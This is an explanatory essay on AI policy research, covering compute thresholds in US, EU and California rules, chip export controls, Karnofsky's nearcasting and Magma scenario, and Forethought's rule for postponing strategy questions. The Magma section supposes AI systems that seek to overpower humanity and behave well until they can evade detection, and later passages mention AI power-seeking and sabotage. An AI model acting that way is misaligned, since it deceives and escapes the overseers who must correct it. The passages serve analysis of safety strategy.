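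On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cloud providers also had to report foreign customers who trained models above that threshold. A number that matches earlier research is harder to explain by coincidence than a shared theme such as the importance of chips.

Most of the public record of RAND's role comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz. In a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged helping the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had offered initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. Cruz overstated the overlap when he wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations.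 Alstott had suggested letting reviewers hold back unsafe models, whereas the order asked developers for reports.

Even here, the direction of influence is uncertain. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before joining RAND, so the number may originally have come from conversations with officials.

Negotiators agreed on the European Union's AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after the American order. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The timing is consistent with Europe having borrowed the American method but doesn't prove it, and the European threshold is ten times lower.

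California adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in a law of September 2025. President Trump had revoked the federal order in January of that year. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with the same threshold in 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models, and had then asked a group of academics for advice. His office said that the new law built on their report. The report therefore had a documented influence on the law as a whole, but the threshold had already appeared in the federal order and the vetoed bill.

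| Rule | Threshold | What follows | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | The Commerce Secretary could update it until the order's revocation |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | The Commission can amend it |
| California's law, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures and incident reports, with more duties for the largest companies | A state agency recommends updates every year |

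### Estimating a model's training compute

A good estimate of the number of operations needed to train most language models is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs two operations with each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

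Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. The same model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to cross the American threshold.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. Suppose a company has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need about 69 days for a run of this size. If the company kept all the chips busy for ten weeks but claimed to have used a tenth as much compute, the regulator would have reason to question the claim.

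If a model activates only part of its network for each token, N should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the European threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

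### What the thresholds miss

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that governments had adopted compute thresholds without good evidence that the thresholds track risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and ability was uncertain and changing quickly. One of her lab's models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, a model from two years earlier with 176 billion. She thought that if governments used thresholds at all, they should adjust them as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

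The thresholds become outdated partly because algorithms improve. At the rate in the Epoch AI data discussed above, training becomes about three times as efficient each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European line. Meanwhile, developers spend more on each run, so models that nobody considers unusually dangerous begin to cross the European line. When Hammond (2023) testified to Congress in December 2023, no company had deployed a model above the American threshold.

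Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. If a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens generated by a much stronger model, the run takes 9.6 × 10²² operations, about 1% of the European threshold. The small model may still pick up many of the larger one's abilities. A regulator could count the larger model's compute as well, but would first have to find out where the text came from.

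Newer models also become more capable when they reason for longer during use. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 405-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as much compute and may solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so its legal status is too.

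Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. In 2024, Lennart Heim, a leading contributor to that year's paper on compute, and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute works best as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Compute is useful for this because nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists, but companies plan large training runs well ahead and so know beforehand whether they will exceed the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons finds this point about planning in the introductory text of the AI Act.

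The filter argument deals well with false alarms, since a closer look can clear a harmless model, but it is less convincing about dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be examined. The rules do cover some of these models. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, and the American order had a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

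For general-purpose models, the defence of compute thresholds depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest models. If they do, a threshold gives governments warning of what smaller models will soon be able to do. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, an ability that first requires 10²⁶ operations would require only 10²⁵ about two years later. Governments could use that time to prepare, but a threshold cannot permanently keep the ability out of smaller models.

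### Whether the export controls worked

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that controls on chipmaking equipment significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking, while the effects of controls on chips are less clear.

The controls did not stop Chinese progress. Huawei later released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, which CSIS called a legitimate breakthrough, though not equal to the world's best. Khan's 2019 forecast of 90 nanometres now looks far too pessimistic about China, but it assumed that three countries would deny China all their advanced equipment and that China's existing machines would wear out. The chip is consistent with a more limited forecast by Khan and Flynn, that China would not get past 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future without ASML's best machines.

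Supporters of the chip controls point to the American lead in computing power. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China, and notes that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name a shortage of chips as their greatest bottleneck. Khan is now a fellow at IFP, so the estimate comes from an organisation close to the policy. The shortage is good evidence that the controls restrict supply, but the fivefold lead is weaker evidence because the United States might have had a large lead without them.

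IFP also lists serious failures. Huawei stockpiled restricted components before the rules took effect, and TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the export limits, but IFP thinks Tencent very likely broke a separate supercomputer rule by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

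On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. He said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly diverted its products, and that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, says billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). Some of these chips went to military AI research organisations.

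The smuggling shows a weakness in the original argument. Only a few companies make the machines and chips, so officials can watch them, but after the first sale the chips pass through server makers, cloud companies and resellers in many countries. Chips are small and buyers can use them without the maker's help, so they are easier to smuggle than lithography machines, which are huge, need their maker's engineers and have very few possible buyers.

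Critics add that the controls may strengthen the industry they were meant to hold back. ITIF (2025), a think tank that favours technology exports, argued that effectively banning the H20 went too far, because it cost Nvidia $5.5 billion and gave China more reason to build its own chips. Huang similarly argues that shutting Nvidia out leaves Huawei with a protected home market. In 2020, Khan and Flynn had given much the same reason for continuing to sell chips. Both sides of the present dispute can therefore quote CSET's research, which makes it even harder to tell what policy the research led to.

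### The law in December 2026

The restrictions on China remain in force, but the White House has sold exceptions to them. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales in China in exchange for export approvals. In December six senators from both parties introduced a bill that would stop the government, for at least 30 months, from licensing chips more powerful than those it already allowed (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). The administration soon cleared sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

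The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes several further bills that Congress is considering. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require advanced processors to carry location tracking. The Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools, and another bill would stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Singapore.

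These proposals follow the supply chain fairly closely, from machines to chips to cloud access. CSET's 2021 decision tree also included controls on cloud computing. Again, the resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that the research influenced the proposals, because anyone who studied the smuggling cases would look for the same gaps.

### Rough numbers and urgent decisions

The thresholds became law within months of the first public proposals, when, as Alstott told the Senate, the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities was in its infancy. Several people at the time understood the limits of compute as a measure quite well. Hammond told Congress within weeks of the order that dangerous abilities do not necessarily depend on the scale of training. Sastry and colleagues listed better algorithms and dangerous small models among the problems with using compute, and advised governments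 to revisit their controls periodically. Both the order and the AI Act let officials change the thresholds.

Waiting for a better measure would also have had drawbacks. A rough number was good enough for the American threshold, which mainly required companies to send reports, so mistakes did limited harm. Misclassifying a model either caused some unnecessary paperwork or left the government no worse informed than before.

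The same threshold becomes harder to defend as more depends on it. If crossing it brings heavy duties, developers have a reason to stay just under it, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 around the export limits. A threshold can also stay in use after the reason for choosing it no longer holds. RAND's witnesses chose 10²⁶ in 2023 because it was larger than anything then in existence, but California adopted it two years later, when that was no longer true.

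A power to revise the thresholds helps only if someone uses it. Lawmakers could have made the thresholds expire after two years, about as long as a tenfold gap lasts, unless a regulator showed that they still picked out the right models. California came closest to this with a law that requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

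## Choosing questions by when the answer is needed

The officials who set compute thresholds in 2023 could not wait for a better measure. Most strategy researchers have no such deadline, so they must work out for themselves which answers people will need soon. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky suggested doing this by imagining that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one, and asking what people should do. In 2026 Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggested postponing any question that future AI systems could help answer in time.

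### Karnofsky's nearcasting

Karnofsky's proposal grew out of his difficulty, as a funder, in finding actions to recommend. He thought AI could make this the most important century in history, but an action that helps on one theory of how AI will develop may do harm on another. For example, developers should coordinate and slow down if the main danger is competitive pressure, but it may help to speed up a careful developer if the main danger is that the wrong one builds advanced AI first. To choose between these actions, he needed to know such things as how serious the threat from misaligned AI was, which is hard to judge for a technology that might be decades away.

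Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI while assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Karnofsky took the name from "nowcasting". FiveThirtyEight, for example, used to estimate who would win an election held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on polling day.

He thought a nearcast would be a useful starting point because once researchers know what would be best in a world like today's, they can ask which expected changes would alter the advice. He also thought preparation would matter most if AI arrived early, because people would have little time to react and few others would have thought about it. This argument can hold even if early arrival is fairly unlikely. For example, if early arrival has a 20% chance but an hour of preparation does ten times as much good in that case, the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 =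 2 units of expected benefit, while the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Finally, researchers could repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions changed. Karnofsky did not consider this good feedback, but he expected to learn more from it than from endlessly refining a picture of a world 30 years away.

He worried mainly that people may be bad at reasoning about imaginary futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in places afterwards. But he noted that earlier futurists had rarely attached probabilities to their predictions, so their record proves little about what careful work could do. Some features of the future are also much easier to predict than others. For example, people can be confident that the climate will warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

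### What the imaginary company should do

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) applied the method to Magma, an imaginary AI company borrowed from Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It trains models by letting them attempt many kinds of task and rewarding the behaviour that human judges approve of. It has between six months and two years before a less careful rival could deploy something similar. Nobody can tell much about what happens inside the models, and the economy is not yet growing explosively.

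The scenario assumes that this kind of training, done in the obvious way, produces systems that try to overpower humanity. Penalising bad behaviour doesn't solve this, because it may teach a system to behave well until it can get away with behaving badly. Magma's own AI could therefore cause a catastrophe, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, someone less careful might go ahead, which he calls inaction risk.

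He answers that Magma should build systems safe enough to help with both risks. These systems could find and fix security holes before a misaligned AI exploits them, do alignment research, or help governments check that nobody is breaking an agreement. To do this, they need to answer questions honestly, accept correction and make their reasoning easy to follow. If Magma asks for a better solar panel, for example, it should want an explanation that engineers can learn from and use themselves. A list of factory instructions that works for no apparent reason would be more dangerous, even if the panel were just as good.

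Karnofsky concludes that Magma should constantly test whether its methods are working. If a serious threat remains, it should collect the evidence and use it to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. A failed attempt at alignment could therefore still reduce inaction risk, provided other companies and governments believed the evidence. Researchers can already study what kind of demonstration would persuade a rival that its own systems have the same fault.

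Two researchers who extended the Magma scenario concluded that a company should sometimes prefer to let a competitor try instead. Suppose one company has a 10% chance of building a system it could trust with the future, and a second company has a 4% chance. If the first company had a perfect test for its finished system, it would discover 90% of the time that it had failed, and it should then prefer to give the second company a chance. The researchers suggested that companies agree beforehand to deploy the best-aligned system, whoever built it.

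They also questioned Karnofsky's technique of punishing hard-to-detect deception especially severely to make up for how rarely it is caught. They argued that the supervisor would need a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a model produces a million answers, 1,000 of them deceptive, and the supervisor catches 10% of the deceptive ones but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would punish 100 deceptive answers and 9,990 honest ones, so about 99% of the severe punishments would fall on honest answers. A laboratory can measure false-alarm rates on current models, so this question is more practical than whether alignment is hard in general.

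The two researchers agreed on a scenario but still disagreed widely about its outcome. One gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other gave it 56%. Their central estimates of the relative change in AI risk from doubling or halving the effort to reduce it were 3% and 0.4%, so the same grant would achieve about seven times as much on one estimate as on the other. Nearcasting had removed disagreement about dates and training methods, but not about how hard the problem was or how much more work would help.

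### The name and the missing feedback

One commenter called the use of the word "nearcasting" "pretty fake" and worried that its similarity to "nowcasting" would give Karnofsky's exercise undeserved credibility. Nowcasting deserves some trust because election forecasters and meteorologists have a record of success and soon find out when they are wrong. Karnofsky's exercise has no such record. The commenter proposed calling it "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead.

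The complaint is fair. If two nearcasts made four years apart disagree, we learn that the advice depends on something that changed, but not whether either was right. Karnofsky acknowledged this weakness, but readers who encounter only the term "nearcast" will not see his caveats.

He also acknowledged that the least realistic part of the scenario is its speed. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it did in 2022, the change that follows must be extremely fast, faster than he expected. He kept the assumption because one momentous choice is easier to think about than the twentieth release of the year, when each model is only slightly more capable and dangerous than the last. Readers can therefore put more trust in advice that doesn't depend on the speed. Magma's need for evidence that would persuade outsiders doesn't depend on it, but its lead of at least six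 months may. A company with a lead of only a few weeks could carry out very little of the plan.

### Forethought's rule for postponing questions

In February 2026, three researchers published an essay for Forethought about what to work on in AI strategy, where there are more open questions than the people working on them can answer. At some point, AI will greatly increase the amount of strategy research anyone can do. A paper written now may add very little if people will not face its question until after that point, because far more and better work will exist by then. The three therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on decisions that people must make before AI can provide this help, and on making the help come sooner or work better.

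They define the early period as ending a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its present level. They roughly guessed that this would take five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years. They group the questions they consider most urgent into five clusters.

| Cluster | An example |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Which institutions will still matter as AI spreads, and which will fall apart? |
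| Preparing for early challenges | Could AI systems seek power dangerously before they are superintelligent? |
| Looking ahead | Which early choices will be hard to reverse? |
| Finding what people can influence | Which kinds of work should people automate first? |
| Clarifying basic concepts | Which AI systems should people think of as entities, and which as tools? |

For issues that belong to a later stage, the essay's default is that a question can wait unless researchers have a definite reason to take it up now. Questions about how to divide galaxies among future owners can wait, as can the design of a legal system for people and superintelligent agents to share. Rules for managing weaker AI systems cannot wait, especially if they might lead to later ones. The essay would drop the question of exactly which goals would make a misaligned AI accept a bargain rather than resort to sabotage,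 but keep the question of whether AI systems capable of bargaining will appear early. On AI welfare, it would postpone detailed rules for how companies should respond when a model reports suffering, but keep the question of which decisions made now would be hard to undo.

Even a postponed topic should get a cheap first look, in case the judgement that it can wait turns out to be wrong.

This rule conflicts with several others described earlier. Dafoe told newcomers to start with whatever most interested them. The essay treats curiosity as one guide among several but argues that more work should follow deadlines. MIRI worked backward from a safe superintelligence. The Forethought researchers doubt that anyone can reason reliably across so many changes in between, so they would look ahead only to roughly the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold.

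The rule also counts against some nearcasting. The essay criticises plans in which superintelligence appears in a world that is otherwise much like the present. Magma's first systems need not be superintelligent, but Karnofsky's scenario also places them in a world much like today's. If AI progress is fairly continuous, as Forethought generally assumes, a real Magma would have years of experience with slightly weaker systems and could ask them for advice. Karnofsky's early thinking would be much more useful if progress is sudden, because Magma would then have neither that experience nor that advice.

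### The exception for basic concepts

The essay's fifth cluster covers conceptual questions, such as what counts as an entity, that no official is waiting to have answered. The researchers include it among the urgent questions partly because better concepts would help with the other four clusters. They also expect AI to become good at research that uses existing concepts before it becomes good at inventing new ones. If so, a useful concept developed now would improve all the research that AI later did with it.

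Some conceptual work may also take a long time no matter how many researchers work on it, because each step depends on the one before. The essay's example is the question of how beings of vastly different abilities and sizes could live together well. People may not need the answer until much later, but they may have to start early to have it in time.

One reader doubted that this exception was worthwhile, since work on concepts is the slowest to do and the hardest to judge. Forethought's argument makes it easy to justify almost any philosophical project. A stricter version would require the researcher to name an urgent question that people are struggling to answer because they lack the concept. The essay comes close to this when it discusses checks and balances. People need to know soon which legal safeguards will stop working once AI does much of the work of government, and existing ideas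 about officials may not cover software.

### How much value present work loses

The philosopher Toby Ord accepted the logic of the essay but thought uncertainty made its argument much weaker. Nobody knows for certain which topics will receive over 100 times as much work before people need the results. For example, AI research might take off inside one company that ignores a topic, or people might need the answer sooner than expected.

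Suppose a project would be worth 100 units if nobody did much further work on its topic, but at most about 1 if a flood of AI research arrives in time. With a 50% chance of the flood, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, or about half. With a 90% chance, it is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, or about a tenth. In general, if later work makes the project redundant with probability p and nothing else changes, the project keeps roughly 1 − p of its value.

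Halving a project's value often won't change the decision to do it, because the best project on one topic can easily be more than twice as good as the best on another. So Ord concluded that researchers should consider timing when choosing a topic but should not use it to rule topics out.

He made a similar point about dividing effort across a whole field. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so the first year of work on a topic helps far more than the hundredth. The value of one more year is then proportional to I/x, where I is the topic's importance and x is the total work on it so far. If that year's work has a probability p of being redundant, its expected value is proportional to (1 − p)I/x. The best division makes this value equal for every topic, because otherwise moving work from one topic to another would help. Total work on each topic should therefore be proportional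 to (1 − p)I.

For example, suppose a field has 16 researcher-years to spend on three new topics.

| Chance that AI makes the work redundant | Years if equally important | Years if the last is five times as important |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 |

Even the topic with a 90% chance of redundancy gets a year of work, which is more than a token amount in a field this small. If that topic is five times as important as the others, it should get as much work as the topic with a 50% chance. But these totals include past work, so a topic that people have already studied heavily might need no more for now.

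Ord noted that his example allowed only overwhelming AI help or none, and he was not sure how best to relax this. One way is to keep the logarithmic returns and add an intermediate case. Suppose people have done ten years of work on a topic, and AI will later add the equivalent of 0, 10 or 1,000 years, each with a one-in-three chance. Another year of work now keeps all of its value in the first case, half in the second and about 1% in the third, for an average of about 50%. The discount is smaller than the two-thirds chance of some AI help because modest help leaves people with plenty to do.

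### Replies about influence and likelihood

Owen (owencb), one of the essay's three authors, agreed with the arithmetic but not with treating the matter as a simple discount. In Owen's view, a project done in case AI help fails to arrive should be designed for that situation, and its value then depends on how much influence people have if the help doesn't arrive. Owen thought such futures looked considerably worse than the others, but was unsure whether people could do more or less good in them.

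How much good present work does in the cases where it isn't made redundant could matter more than the discount for redundancy. A project with a 90% chance of redundancy keeps a tenth of its value. If present work does three times as much good as usual in the remaining cases, the project keeps 30%, and if it does a third as much, the project keeps about 3%. Ord agreed that conditioning on those cases was technically correct, though he thought it was easier to do within a project than when choosing between projects.

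The two also agreed that people could try to make it more likely that AI help arrives in time. That might be the best use of a strategist's time, since a small improvement would help with every postponed question.

They disagreed about how often anyone could be more than 90% sure that the help would come. Owen thought such confidence was reasonable for tasks that would be very easy relative to people's abilities by then. He imagined someone before the industrial revolution correctly predicting that there would be far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. Ord could imagine being that confident about a few topics, but he thought too much could go wrong with most. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools, ideas might take years to spread before anyone acted on them, and AI might become excellent at engineering well before it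 was any good at philosophy.

The moon analogy is less reassuring because governments had well over a century between early industry and the first landing to develop the relevant expertise, while the gap between AI that can do good strategy research and AI that creates the hardest strategic problems might last only months. Christiano expects that period to be chaotic and, unlike Forethought, concludes that large projects should be under way before it begins.

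### Preparation that takes time

Some preparation takes more than thinking. A reader of the essay gave the example of monitoring for dangerous diseases, which needs equipment and trained staff as well as a plan. Building a political coalition also takes time, even if an AI can write its manifesto quickly.

Researchers therefore have to count back from the date when people must begin to act. Suppose a treaty has to be in force in five years and will take four years to negotiate. Negotiators then need the main research within a year. If AI will multiply research capacity in three years, that will be before the treaty takes effect but two years too late to shape the opening position. Applying Forethought's rule gives the right result here only if "when the answer is needed" means the start of negotiations rather than the date the treaty takes effect.

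A question without a deadline could also be put off forever, with good reasons at every stage. According to the essay, waiting will always bring more and better AI labour, even after the early period is over.

Another reader, who had experience of scenario planning, pointed out that such exercises are often valuable mainly because they bring decision-makers together to think about the future. If an AI produced the scenarios on request, decision-makers might get less practice at this. Similarly, Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of governance research comes from something other than the written product. If he was right, even a perfect supply of AI-written papers would replace only about a fifth of that value, although officials might come to rely on AI advisers too.

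A third reader wondered whether Forethought should be doing strategy at all, or putting everything into a successful handover to AI. The reader also gave a good reason to do both, which is that it is easier to hire for a job you have done, and someone who has struggled with a question will be better at judging an AI's answer to it.

### Which kinds of research AI can already do

Both proposals depend on the order in which AI acquires skills. If AI becomes a good strategist early, a real company in Magma's position can ask it for a plan, and researchers can safely leave most late-stage questions alone. If AI can build its successors before it can reason well about what to do with them, people will have to make the most important choices largely without its help.

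The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI's help in November 2026, after mathematicians had sought a proof for more than 150 years. A mathematician who postponed work on the problem in 2024, expecting AI to solve it, would have been right.

AI has also become good at some experimental safety research. Anthropic had AI agents design extra training to correct ten faults in a language model, including deception and flattery. It measured how far each method closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, without making the model less capable. They also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. A model trained with the best method remained safer in a separate audit with longer conversations.

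In both cases something outside the AI could show whether an answer was good, since a computer can check a proof and a test can score a training method. Ord has argued that being able to check answers affects which skills improve fastest. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks where they can verify the answer automatically and that they care enough about to train on. He therefore expects benchmark results to exaggerate how good the models are at other tasks. Few strategic questions have answers that a program can verify.

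Business strategy is a partial exception, because a simulation can measure performance. Researchers had 34 language models play a business-school game in which a company divides its money between an established battery business and a new technology. Some models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students. Several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse because they favoured the existing business at the expense of future growth. All these models are now old, and current ones may play well, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model which is better at most things will also be better at strategy.

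Philosophy and forecasting the effects of AI are harder to score. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, point out that many of the tasks people hope to give AI, such as planning for later risks, offer no practical way to learn from experiment. They combined three benchmarks into an index of how well models handle conceptual arguments. The index could show whether models' conceptual ability is catching up with their mathematical ability. A high score would still be weaker evidence than a checked proof, because people have to judge which arguments are good, and they often disagree on the most important questions.

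The evidence so far fits Ord's worry about uneven progress better than it fits an even advance across all kinds of research, but it does not show that the gap will last. Mathematics also involves new concepts, and an AI that can invent them there may soon do so in other fields. Still, even a short gap would cause trouble if companies had to make irreversible choices during it.

Researchers could therefore use a different discount for each part of a project. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will soon make human work on a well-defined theorem redundant, but only a 40% chance that it will do the same for deciding which theorem would matter for safety. Working on the theorem now would then keep about 10% of its value, and working on which theorem to choose would keep about 60%. On these invented figures, ARC's staff should leave as many proofs as they can to AI and spend their own time defining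 what makes an estimate "mechanistic". MIRI's old list would divide similarly, into theorems that an AI could attempt today and the question of whether they would apply to a neural network.

Forethought's hundredfold threshold also needs a measure. A hundred times as many reports would not be enough if officials could read no more than before, or if the reports were persuasive but wrong. Funders could have AI systems and human experts separately review new strategy reports before publication, with each reviewer recording the assumption they consider weakest. After a few years, some of those assumptions would have failed, as Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress did, and funders could see which reviewers had identified them.
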